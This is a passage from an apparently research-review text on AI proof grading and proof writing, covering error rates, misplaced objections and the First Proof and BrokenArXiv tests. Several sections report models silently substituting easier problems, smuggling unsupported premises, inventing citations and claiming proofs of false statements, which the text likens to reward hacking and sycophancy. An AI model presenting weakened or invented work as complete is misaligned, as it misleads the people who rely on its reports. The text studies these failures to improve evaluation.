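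None of these studies compares false alarms on surprising theorems with false alarms on unsurprising ones. Without that comparison, we can infer little, even from a rate of 67%, about how many of the wrong objections come from learned expectations.

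## Misplaced objections to correct proofs

A misplaced objection is a criticism that would hold against the usual argument for a theorem but does not hold against the argument given. The mathematics in such an objection can be correct, whereas the models that rejected the Jacobian counterexample got a calculation wrong.

Here is an invented example. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A common explanation is to pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each of the n/2 pairs adds up to n + 1. This explanation has a gap when n is odd, because the middle number has no partner.

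Now suppose a proof writes the sum twice, once in each direction:

$$\begin{aligned}S&=1+2+\cdots+(n-1)+n\\ S&=n+(n-1)+\cdots+2+1\end{aligned}$$

To find the sum S of the numbers from 1 to n, the proof writes them in one row and again in reverse order in a second row below. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so 2S = n(n + 1) and S = n(n + 1)/2. A grader objects that the proof fails for odd n because the middle number has no partner. That is a fair criticism of the common explanation, which pairs numbers within a single row, but in this proof every number has a partner in the other row. When n is 5, the middle column is 3 + 3 = 6, the same as all the others.

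The objection alone would not show interference, because a grader that had lost track of the argument might have guessed at a likely-sounding fault. Many mistaken objections are also of a different kind, such as a request for detail that most readers don't need. For example, the grader might complain that the proof never justifies adding the numbers column by column, but it could make the same complaint about the common explanation.

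### Two error rates

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to grade proofs. The grader receives a problem and a proof, sometimes with a reference solution or a marking scheme, and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers use the results to compare models or pick the best of several attempts, and developers use them as rewards in training.

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct proofs that it rejects, and its false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. If a fraction c of the proofs in a test are correct, then

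$$\text{accuracy}=c\,(1-r)+(1-c)(1-a)$$

When c is small, r has little effect on accuracy.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most at school level. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. The researchers then tested models as graders on 292 of these proofs, of which 36% were correct.

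In this test, 64% of the proofs are wrong, so a program that rejected every proof unread would score 64%. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, so 10.7% of its verdicts were wrong. Its accuracy alone doesn't show how many of those errors were rejections of correct proofs, so it could have rejected anywhere from none of the correct proofs to about 30% of them (0.107/0.36).

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports results on proofs in a very small formal language. Unlike the other test, this one contains mostly correct proofs, with 247 correct and 53 incorrect. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs and invented an error in each. A grader that rejects every proof would score 18% on this test, compared with 64% on the other.

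"False positive" means accepting a bad proof in some of these studies and rejecting a good one in others, so comparing them requires checking the definitions.

### How often graders reject correct proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten fields, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

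False acceptance was by far the more common error. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had rejected, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6%, and GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false rejection rate, at 12.3%.

DeepSeek-V3 also had the overall pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2% against 67.7%. The match came from two kinds of error that largely cancelled out:

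$$0.677\times(1-0.123)+0.323\times0.396\approx0.722$$

About a fifth of its verdicts were wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 rejected about one in eight correct proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and every correct proof written in the small formal language. Unfamiliar notation might explain the difference, but so might the many tiny steps in formal proofs or the different problems and instructions in the two tests. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected only 12% of the formal proofs.

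In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked. The problems came from undergraduate and doctoral examinations, textbooks and a student contest. The table gives both error rates as percentages for some of the 11 graders.

| Grader | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 61.3 |
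| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 35.0 |

Most graders that rejected few correct proofs accepted many wrong ones, as one would expect if the graders differed largely in their threshold for rejecting a proof. Different thresholds don't fully explain the results, though, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both measures.

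The rates are probably higher than they would be for typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy for it to judge.

### What graders object to

The available evidence mostly points to excessive strictness, rather than learned expectations, as the main cause of false rejections. If learned expectations caused most of them, many of the objections should describe faults that belong to some other proof.

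The experts who marked the proofs for Kong and colleagues separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it penalized too strictly. It seems to have treated small flaws as fatal, a mistake that doesn't require any expectation about how the proof should go.

The wording of the grading prompt also has a large effect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same olympiad proofs with three different prompts. A strict prompt that called for step-by-step evaluation made the models reject more correct proofs. The researchers suggest that a model grading step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. With GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, this prompt lowered balanced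 accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on wrong ones) by 27.3%.

The theorems, the proofs and each model's training were the same under every prompt, so a prior about the theorem cannot by itself explain the difference. Such a prior could still contribute if strict instructions make a model more willing to act on a vague sense that something looks wrong.

Some objections come from taking a text too literally. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) includes a proof that divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem statement required only that the matrix be positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on the diagonal and so could make the proof divide by zero. A human expert accepted the proof because the matrices people use in this setting normally have positive diagonals. The AI checker followed the stated definition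 and rejected it. Models have similarly refuted some conjectures only as they were literally worded.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers the use of AI agents in economic theory, comes closer to describing misplaced objections. It reports that an AI checker's false alarms included mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. A checker that reads a formula by a different convention from the text's own is criticising a claim that isn't in the text. The paper does not count these cases.

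The other report concerns solutions in which the solver tries a wrong approach, abandons it and then gives a complete proof. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), human markers grade the final argument, but an AI grader gave some of these solutions almost no marks because of the early mistakes. Its criticism applied to the abandoned argument, which was still on the page, so the error came from misreading the context, not from the grader's training.

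### Correct proofs by an unusual route

Gonzalez and colleagues attribute some false rejections to learned expectations. They say DeepSeek-V3 was harsh because it failed to generalise beyond standard proof templates, and they suspect that graders marked down correct algorithms for differing from the versions common in training. They did not test either explanation.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were much harsher than the experts in complex analysis, scoring proofs lower by 0.14 and 0.15 on average. This fits poorly with the idea that models object to proofs because they are unfamiliar, since the same paper describes complex analysis as a field where proofs often follow a standard recipe. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the low marks to the models marking proofs down for omitting routine steps, which human experts let pass without comment. If so, the models were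 too strict about familiar proofs.

The most direct test would compare two groups of correct proofs, one that follows the reference solution and one that uses a different argument. A grader that relies on the usual argument should wrongly reject more of the second group. None of the grading studies described here reports false rejections separately for the two groups.

Designers of graders expect this problem. One grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) includes an instruction to treat the reference solution as an example of a sufficient proof, not as the only acceptable one. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each olympiad problem from an online forum, had a model group them by similarity, and graded each new proof against the group it most resembled. The resulting scores were closer to the human marks, which may be because each proof was compared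 with the right method. However, the system also broke the reference solution into steps and built a marking scheme from it, and either of these could have helped.

RefGrader could also produce misplaced objections, because it counts any contradiction between a proof and the reference solution matched to it as an error in the proof. If a proof takes a route that no reference solution takes, the closest match may make different intermediate claims.

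In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight model graders the official solution along with the proof. If seeing a reference solution made graders more likely to reject correct proofs that took other routes, accuracy might have fallen. It rose for four graders and fell for four, with changes between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, none clearly different from chance. This is weak evidence, because the models may already have known the usual solution, and a rise in false rejections could have offset a fall in false acceptances.

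A proper test would need pairs of correct proofs of the same theorem, one conventional and one unusual, matched for length and detail, with a formal version of each to rule out hidden errors. It would also need a flawed version of every proof, to show whether a grader judges unusual proofs less accurately or just rejects them more readily.

Even good human marking could hide a model's misplaced objections. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit for valid proofs that took a different approach, but acknowledge that the marks may still undercount these proofs. If an expert and a model both reject the same unusual but correct proof, the model's verdict counts as correct.

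### Proofs of false statements

Models also make the opposite mistake and claim to prove false statements. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe BrokenArXiv, a test for this mistake on their MathArena platform. Each question asks a model to try to prove a false statement from research mathematics.

For the first version, the researchers altered true results from the abstracts of recent papers. Since August 2026 they have used earlier claims that a recent paper refutes, such as a conjecture. One question is to prove that, in some group with an odd number of elements, two randomly chosen elements have exactly a 1/17 chance of giving the same product in either order, but no such group exists.

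A model gets no points for claiming a proof and one for proving a different statement without disclosing the change. It gets two for disclosing the change or reporting that it could not prove the statement, and three for identifying the statement as false. A model that always reported finding no proof would therefore score 66.7%.

When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. On the harder August edition, GPT-6 Astra never did so in its 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of proof on that edition either.

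In the October edition, other models had still not caught up with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 80.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 77.8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0%, DeepSeek V4.1 49.7% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%, and all three would have done better by always giving up. A lack of mathematical ability does not explain Gemini's result, since it got 83.0% on that month's research questions with definite answers, where Kimi got 45.7%.

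Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so a model that called everything false would get full marks. A high score is good evidence that a model rarely claims to have proved a false statement, but it doesn't measure how often the model rejects true ones. Measuring that would require true statements from the same papers.

### Familiarity or agreement?

A model might reject sound proofs that look strange and accept flawed ones that look normal because it judges proofs by their resemblance to ones it knows. The same habit might lead it to try to prove a false conjecture that resembles many true theorems.

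Some evidence supports the part about accepting flawed work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

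Models also have trouble judging their own proofs, which presumably fit their learned expectations. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% of those by each of three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs. However, a model that makes a mistake through misunderstanding will probably miss the same mistake when grading, whether or not the proof looks familiar.

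There is much less evidence for the claim about rejecting correct proofs, since nobody has shown that graders reject them more often when the approach is unusual.

The main alternative explanation for proofs of false statements is that the model is agreeing with the user. A request to prove something implies that it is true, and the model may accept this. *BrokenMath* (2025), an earlier test built on false theorems, treats such proofs as sycophancy, the usual term for agreeing too readily with a user. Gonzalez and colleagues saw something similar in graders, which sometimes deducted marks when a solver correctly noticed a false premise in the problem.

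Models can overlook a false premise even when nobody asks for a proof. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, edited school and competition problems so that they no longer made sense. In one, a man earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of what remains and gives his daughter $700, though he has only $500 by then. A model might answer that he has −$200 left, or change the numbers without saying so.

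In their tests, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, solved 85.8% of the original problems and scored 0.43 out of 1 for spotting the flaws in the edited ones. The version with extra mathematical training solved 89.4% of the originals but scored only 0.27 on the flaws. Extra practice on well-posed problems may have strengthened the expectation that every problem has an answer. It's harder to see why it would have made the model more likely to defer to the user. Another possible explanation is that the training weakened the model's ability to do anything except calculate.

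Agreement could also explain some false rejections, if it includes going along with what the user seems to expect. A demand for strict checking implies that there are errors to find, just as a request for a proof implies that a proof exists. Strict prompts do increase false rejections, and of the possible causes, this one has the best experimental support. For false statements, the evidence suggests that both agreement and habit contribute. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking models to prove, disprove or assess the same claims, some well-known conjectures and others obscure.

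### When the human marker is wrong

All these error rates depend on the human marks being correct. To check the marks, Dekoninck and colleagues had two people mark about a tenth of their proofs, and the two agreed 90.4% of the time. If the markers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905.

That is enough to distort the false rejection rate. In the set of 292 proofs, the markers labelled 36% correct. If they were equally likely to pass a wrong proof and to fail a correct one, about 9% of the proofs they labelled correct were wrong. A perfect grader would reject those proofs and appear to have a false rejection rate of about 9%. QEDBench should have fewer bad labels, because two experts marked each proof where possible and a third settled disagreements. Even so, some of the apparent false rejections in any such study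 may be valid objections that the human markers missed.

This happens with research problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that an expert had worked out. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra was right in each of those cases. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

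*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors and flaws in six physics tests. They traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that had rejected a right answer, and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. For four of the tests, the physicists looked only at questions where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so the proportion of faulty questions in the full tests is lower.

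These physics tests show how a wrong reference answer can make a right answer look wrong. A proof grader that relies on a reference solution faces the same risk. Because the tests compare final answers, they don't measure how people respond to unfamiliar arguments.

Without web access, Astra failed on three more of the 50 problems, two of which it wrongly dismissed as impossible to solve. It solved both when it could search the literature, so missing information is a more likely cause than a learned expectation, although a paper it found could also have corrected a mistaken expectation. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, so chance may also have played a part.

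## Neglected conditions and substituted problems

When a model writes its own proof, it can ignore part of the problem and still produce an argument that reads well. It may drop a condition, apply a true theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover, or solve a better-known problem and present the solution as an answer to the original. The most detailed descriptions of these mistakes come from the first batch of First Proof, the test of unpublished research problems whose second batch Tao discusses.

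In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research in February 2026. They had already solved each one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week. Just before the release, they tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. The mathematician behind each question then commented on the best answers.

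These comments are expert but informal. They often refer to "some attempts" without giving a number, so they can't show how common a mistake was. However, the group had tried about 20 questions and kept only those that a model could restate in its own words before trying to answer. If a model then solved a different problem, it was probably not because the question was too hard to read.

### Question 1: a false premise

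A probability measure assigns a probability to each set of possible outcomes. Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same sets. Moving a bell curve one unit to the right changes the probabilities, but the same sets still have probability zero, so the old and new measures are equivalent. Adding 1/2 to a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 produces a measure that is not equivalent to the original, because the new number lies between 1 and 3/2 half the time and the old one never does.

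Martin Hairer asked about the Φ⁴₃ measure, which comes from quantum field theory and describes a very rough random field in three dimensions. He asked whether adding the same smooth, non-zero function to every field produces a measure equivalent to the original. It does not. The two measures are mutually singular, meaning that some set of fields has probability 1 under one of them and probability 0 under the other.

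In some attempts, the model took as its premise that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field measure, which describes a simpler field that does not interact with itself. Write μ for the Φ⁴₃ measure, ν for the free field measure and T for the shift. The free field measure is equivalent to its own shifted version, so the premise leads to

$$T\mu\sim T\nu\sim\nu\sim\mu$$

where ∼ means "is equivalent to". Hairer notes that the deduction was correct. The premise, however, is false in three dimensions.

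Hairer and Jacopo Peroni's proof describes a set that distinguishes the two measures. They compute a quantity from the first N frequencies of a field and divide it by a power of log N, such as (log N)^{3/4}. For fields drawn from the original measure, the result tends to zero as N grows. For the shifted fields, the result contains an extra term that grows at least as fast as (log N)^{1/4}.

The model's premise is true in two dimensions, and the model may have wrongly applied it to three, which would be interference from a learned expectation. But the model may instead have lacked the information it needed, because the prompt did not say how the two measures are related, and that is specialist knowledge. Stating in the prompt that the measures are not equivalent in three dimensions would distinguish these explanations. If the model still relied on the premise, it would be overriding the text.

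In another answer, GPT-5.2 Pro found a note on Hairer's homepage with a very brief sketch of the proof, and cited the note as if it contained a detailed proof.

### Question 2: one object for every case

It is true that every whole number has a larger one, but false that some whole number is larger than all the others. The two claims differ only in whether the larger number may depend on the number it is compared with.

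Paul Nelson's question depends on the same distinction. It asks whether there is a single function W such that, for every representation π of a certain type, some function V makes a particular integral finite and non-zero. V may depend on π. In some attempts, the model built a W that also depended on π. Nelson calls the requirement that W be independent of π critical, because without it the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. Only some of these attempts included an acknowledgment that the model had solved a weaker problem.

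This is closer to interference than the mistake in Question 1, because the prompt stated the condition and the model's version of the problem was already known. But that version was also easier, and a model that could not solve the full problem might have switched to it whether or not it was familiar.

The best attempt handled W correctly. ChatGPT chose a suitable function and, like Nelson, reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then looked for a V that would keep the quantity inside the integral constant, which is impossible. In the simplest case, the integral is a scaled version of a Gauss sum, such as

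$$e^{2\pi i/5}-e^{4\pi i/5}-e^{6\pi i/5}+e^{8\pi i/5}=\sqrt5$$

The four terms are all different but do not cancel, and a correct proof has to explain why their sum is non-zero. ChatGPT skipped this explanation by appealing to a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which included a condition that, according to Nelson, never holds.

An unsupported premise of this kind can be hard to spot. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought an internal model's attempt at Question 2 was probably correct. It changed its mind after the official comments came out and other mathematicians examined the proof.

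### Question 3: a solved problem in place of a new one

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with a fixed probability for each move. Many such chains settle into a stationary distribution, which gives the share of time spent in each state. Lauren Williams asked for a chain whose stationary distribution matches a formula built from two families of interpolation polynomials. To rule out a trivial answer, she required that the move probabilities not be described using those polynomials.

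The best answers gave the cheap one anyway. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that produces a chain for any distribution. Suppose state A should have probability 3/4 and state B 1/4. The chain always moves from B to A, and it moves from A to B with probability 1/3. The flows in the two directions then balance:

$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac14\times1$$

The 1/3 is 1/4 divided by 3/4, so the recipe requires the target distribution as an input. For Williams's problem, this means using the forbidden polynomials. Some answers replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which satisfied the wording of the condition but not its purpose.

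Another common response replaced the interpolation polynomials with the ordinary ones. An interpolation polynomial is an ordinary polynomial plus terms of lower degree, much as x(x − 1) is x² − x. A solution for one family therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. Williams and two co-authors had already published a solution for the ordinary family.

This is the clearest case of problem substitution in the batch and the best fit to the definition of interference. The question included the word "interpolation", but the model gave the known answer to the version without it, much like the reversions in altered puzzles. The case may not meet the condition about a neutral prior. A model that had never seen the ordinary problem might have failed on Williams's problem in some other way, because solving it took research, though it would not have returned a finished solution to a different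 problem.

Researchers could test this by giving the polynomials invented names and defining them in full. The original question names them without defining them, so a fair comparison would also need a version that keeps the usual names and adds the definitions.

### Question 7: a rule for finite shapes

The Euler characteristic of a solid's surface is its number of vertices minus its edges plus its faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Gluing each point of the surface to the opposite point leaves 4 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces, so the Euler characteristic becomes 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. In general, if a symmetry of a finite shape moves every point, and applying it twice returns each point to where it started, then gluing each point to its partner halves the Euler characteristic.

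Shmuel Weinberger asked whether a certain kind of group that contains an element of order 2 can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover is "rationally acyclic". An element of order 2 has no effect when applied twice. The universal cover is the manifold fully unrolled, as a line is an unrolled circle. It is rationally acyclic if one standard way of counting holes gives the same result for it as for a single point, so its Euler characteristic is 1.

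The halving rule does not by itself rule out the element of order 2, because the universal cover is infinite and the rule can fail for infinite shapes. The element would act on the universal cover and move every point, so if the rule held, gluing would give an Euler characteristic of 1/2, which is impossible. But Weinberger describes an infinite shape with Euler characteristic 1 that still has Euler characteristic 1 after gluing.

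Some of the models' proofs used the halving rule. Others relied on a related statement about fixed points, which Weinberger refutes with the map that slides a line along itself. This map has no fixed points, so the statement implies that a certain number is zero, but the number is −1. He also shows that the approach cannot be repaired. The proofs use only two general properties of the manifold, and a construction by Fowler has rational versions of both properties together with a group of the forbidden kind, so any proof that used only those properties would wrongly rule out Fowler's example.

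The error fits the pattern of interference, since a rule that holds throughout elementary topology replaced the problem's conditions. But the problem was also hard. Weinberger listed it as open in a 2023 book, and a person who had tried for weeks might have made the same wrong argument.

Kong and colleagues classify both violating a theorem's conditions and failing to check them as "theorem misapplication", one of their types of proof error. Models also leave out conditions when they write statements of their own. *MathlibLemma* (2026) had models propose small lemmas for Lean's library, and reports that experts failed to prove 31 of the lemmas they examined. Of these, 25 lacked a necessary assumption, such as continuity or that a set is not empty. Mathematicians often leave such assumptions unstated in ordinary prose, so a model trained on that prose may learn to omit them. These omissions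 are not interference, though, because no text supplied the missing conditions.

Searching the literature does not remove the problem. *Re²Math* (2026), which tests how well models find theorems for research proofs, describes searches that returned true theorems that were unusable in the proof because they covered a different domain or required other assumptions.

### Other attempts at the same questions

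Aletheia is a harness (software that calls a model many times) for writing, checking and revising proofs. Google DeepMind ran two versions of it on the ten FirstProof questions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that, for six of the questions, most of the experts they consulted accepted a solution from at least one version. Neither version offered an answer to the other four.

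Both versions solved Question 2, keeping W independent of π. On Question 7, one version used the halving rule without the finiteness it needs, and the other produced a correct proof. The versions ran on different Gemini models and each tried the question once, so it is unclear why only one made the mistake. The correct proof does show that the familiar rule did not mislead every system of that period.

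The faulty proof was also hard for a checker built on GPT-5.4 to refute precisely. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* attributes this to the scarcity of explicit counterexamples, which are hard to find online and which the model had not learned. The halving rule, by contrast, is standard textbook material. If models often see a rule but almost never see its exceptions, a model checking a proof may share the mistaken expectation of the model that wrote it.

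Question 5 shows how hard it can be to classify a misreading. One version of Aletheia used an archaic definition of the "slice filtration", a tool from algebraic topology, and the experts marked its answer as a misinterpretation. They also said the question was ambiguous, so the wording may not have made clear which definition to use.

OpenAI thought its internal model's attempts at Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were likely to be correct. With Aletheia's six included, only Questions 1 and 3 lacked a solution that either company considered probably right, though several of OpenAI's other attempts were still under review. These are the questions on which Hairer saw a false premise and Williams saw a substituted problem, but with only two questions left over, that could easily be a coincidence.

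### A classification and an audit

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the First Proof comments into four kinds of failure:

- Invented citations. On Question 5, some answers cited lemmas that do not exist, and one made up an entire paper.
- Unsupported premises, which they call "premise smuggling". Their main example is Question 1.
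- Problem substitution, which they call "silent problem reformulation". Their main example is Question 3.
- Gaps between local and global arguments. On Question 8, the model smoothed a surface near each corner and edge but did not show that the separate pieces fitted together.

The categories overlap. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee class the "standard" result in Question 2 as an invented citation, but it could equally count as an unsupported premise.

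They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs, three each for Questions 1 and 5 and two for Question 2. None was correct, and each depended on at least one unsupported premise. One proof for Question 1 opened with the false equivalence Hairer had described, presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

The proofs contained 22 citations. A program matched 16 of them to papers online and could not verify the other six, but the audit did not confirm that any was invented. The matching was loose. The program's evidence for one genuine reference was an unrelated paper on gravitational waves that shared an author's surname with it. Checking citations would not have caught the main errors, because the false claims had no citations.

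Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for unsupported premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a language model whether each matching sentence makes an important claim without proof or citation. It found an unsupported premise in four of the eight proofs, a recall of 50%.

All five sentences that the detector confirmed were real cases, but the audit included only faulty proofs, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. The search also found one harmless use of "well-known", which would have been a useful test, but the program crashed before classifying it.

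The four proofs that the detector missed are the most relevant to interference. Each used a result or formula from a more standard setting without stating that it did so. In one of the proofs for Question 2, for example, the model applied a known theorem about integrals as if a "twist" in the integral made no difference, when the twist was the point of the question. Interference would produce this pattern, but so would partial knowledge, because someone who knows only the standard case has nothing else to apply.

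The audit is small, and one person judged all the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also older and weaker than the models in First Proof, and much weaker than those of late 2026. The result shows that unsupported premises can be common even when invented citations are uncommon, but it does not measure how often current systems rely on such premises.

### Familiar problems or easier ones

A model may substitute a known problem because it is familiar or because it is easier. In Questions 2 and 3, the substituted problem was both.

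An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, favour the explanation based on ease. They tested coding agents from several companies on research problems and saw models swap "for every" and "there exists", add assumptions, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the whole theorem. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test it faces without doing the intended task. They give no figures for how often the models made these changes.

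Researchers tested *ProofCouncil* (2026), a harness that attempts open problems, on questions from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, who then judged the answers. Of the 21 answers they judged, five were complete solutions and two correctly solved easier versions of the problem.

A much larger trial seems at first to show far more substitution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 problems from a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of the answers. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem as Erdős had intended it.

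Most of the other 50 are not examples of interference. The website has its own conventions for technical terms, and nobody had given them to Aletheia. "Convolution", for instance, can mean summing over pairs of numbers with a given sum or over pairs with a given product. For 6, the first reading uses five ordered pairs of positive whole numbers (such as 1 and 5) and the second uses four (such as 2 and 3), so the two readings lead to different problems. Other questions contained errors from the website or from Erdős.

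Text extraction can also remove a condition before anyone reads it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to a lemma about the probability of failure, which was written with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula referred to the probability of success instead. The objection made sense for the damaged formula but not for the one in the manuscript.

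Missing conventions do not explain everything. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), another paper on the same system, reports that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that this was not the intended meaning.

On the altered puzzles of Malek and colleagues, however, models sometimes reverted to the original puzzle even though it was harder than the new version, which familiarity can explain but ease cannot. Research problems rarely allow this comparison, because the known version is usually the easier one. A useful test would be to gather famous hard theorems that become easy when a condition is changed, then count how often models given the easy version attempt the famous one.

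Some failures need neither explanation. On Question 6, Gemini made several correct statements but described the end of the proof so vaguely that Daniel Spielman, who had set the question, doubted the proof could work. ChatGPT replied that it could not answer the question and gave a correct partial result. An and colleagues report that models often write "clearly" at the hardest step while proving routine facts in detail. Gonzalez and colleagues describe models inventing papers and impossible constructions when no textbook method fitted the problem. A vague or invented step at the hardest point may show only that the problem was too hard for the model and that the model did not report this.

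A solution to a weaker problem can be useful if the reader knows that the problem was weakened, so disclosing the change matters. To catch hidden changes in BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues instruct the grader to look for concepts that change meaning partway through a proof and assumptions that appear without explanation. GPT-6 Astra made no such changes on the August edition. This is good evidence of progress on false statements, which have no correct proof, but it does not test whether the model keeps every condition of a true statement.

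### When the text supplies a lemma

Adding or removing a helpful lemma tests more directly whether a model uses what it is given. In most such experiments, the lemma helps. *TheoremBench* (2026) gives provers the same classical theorems with and without supporting results. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B and Goedel-Prover-V2 8B did substantially better with the supporting results, while weaker models gained little. A small gain does not show that learned habits interfered, because a model may simply lack the skill to apply the lemma.

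Strong models may also gain little because they need less help. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) asks models to prove that programs behave correctly. On 460 tasks, removing the helper lemmas lowered Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 92% to 87% and another model's by 14 points. Opus 4.5 could usually work out the missing facts itself, although this took more time and money.

Difficulty also affects how much a hint helps. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes a system that proves results about computer task scheduling. Without the human-written proof hints, the system failed on two relatively hard lemmas that it could otherwise prove. It proved 15 lemmas without the hints but only 12 when the researchers instead hid the library's higher-level lemmas. *HintMR* (2026) found that hints also help small models on four sets of mathematics problems.

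*MathAdv* (2026) reports the result that looks most like interference. It added correct hints in ordinary language to problems in Lean. The hints helped two general DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, which specialises in formal proofs. The paper suggests that they disrupted the specialised models' learned proof patterns, which would mean the models did not ignore the hints. The unfamiliar prompt format might also explain the drop. Researchers could check this by adding ordinary prose with no mathematical advice.

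A model can also rely too much on a supplied theorem. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models theorems that came up often in similar problems, whether or not they suited the current one. Supplying one or two such theorems tended to lower the accuracy of weaker models. In one case, o3-mini dropped a sensible approach after receiving an irrelevant theorem about averages and tried to make the theorem apply.

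Ignoring an available lemma does not always lead to an error. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model could use the definitions, the axioms and every earlier result. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models often rebuilt an argument from basic facts where Euclid cited a theorem he had already proved.

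These proofs were nearly always correct. Experts confirmed between seven and ten errors in each of three runs by Claude Opus 4.6, about 2% of the proofs, and an automatic check found none in the proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All three models habitually started from the foundations, which may well come from training, but this made the proofs longer without making them false. Euclid's theorems are also among the most familiar in mathematics, so a model that skips a lemma can use much other knowledge to complete the proof.

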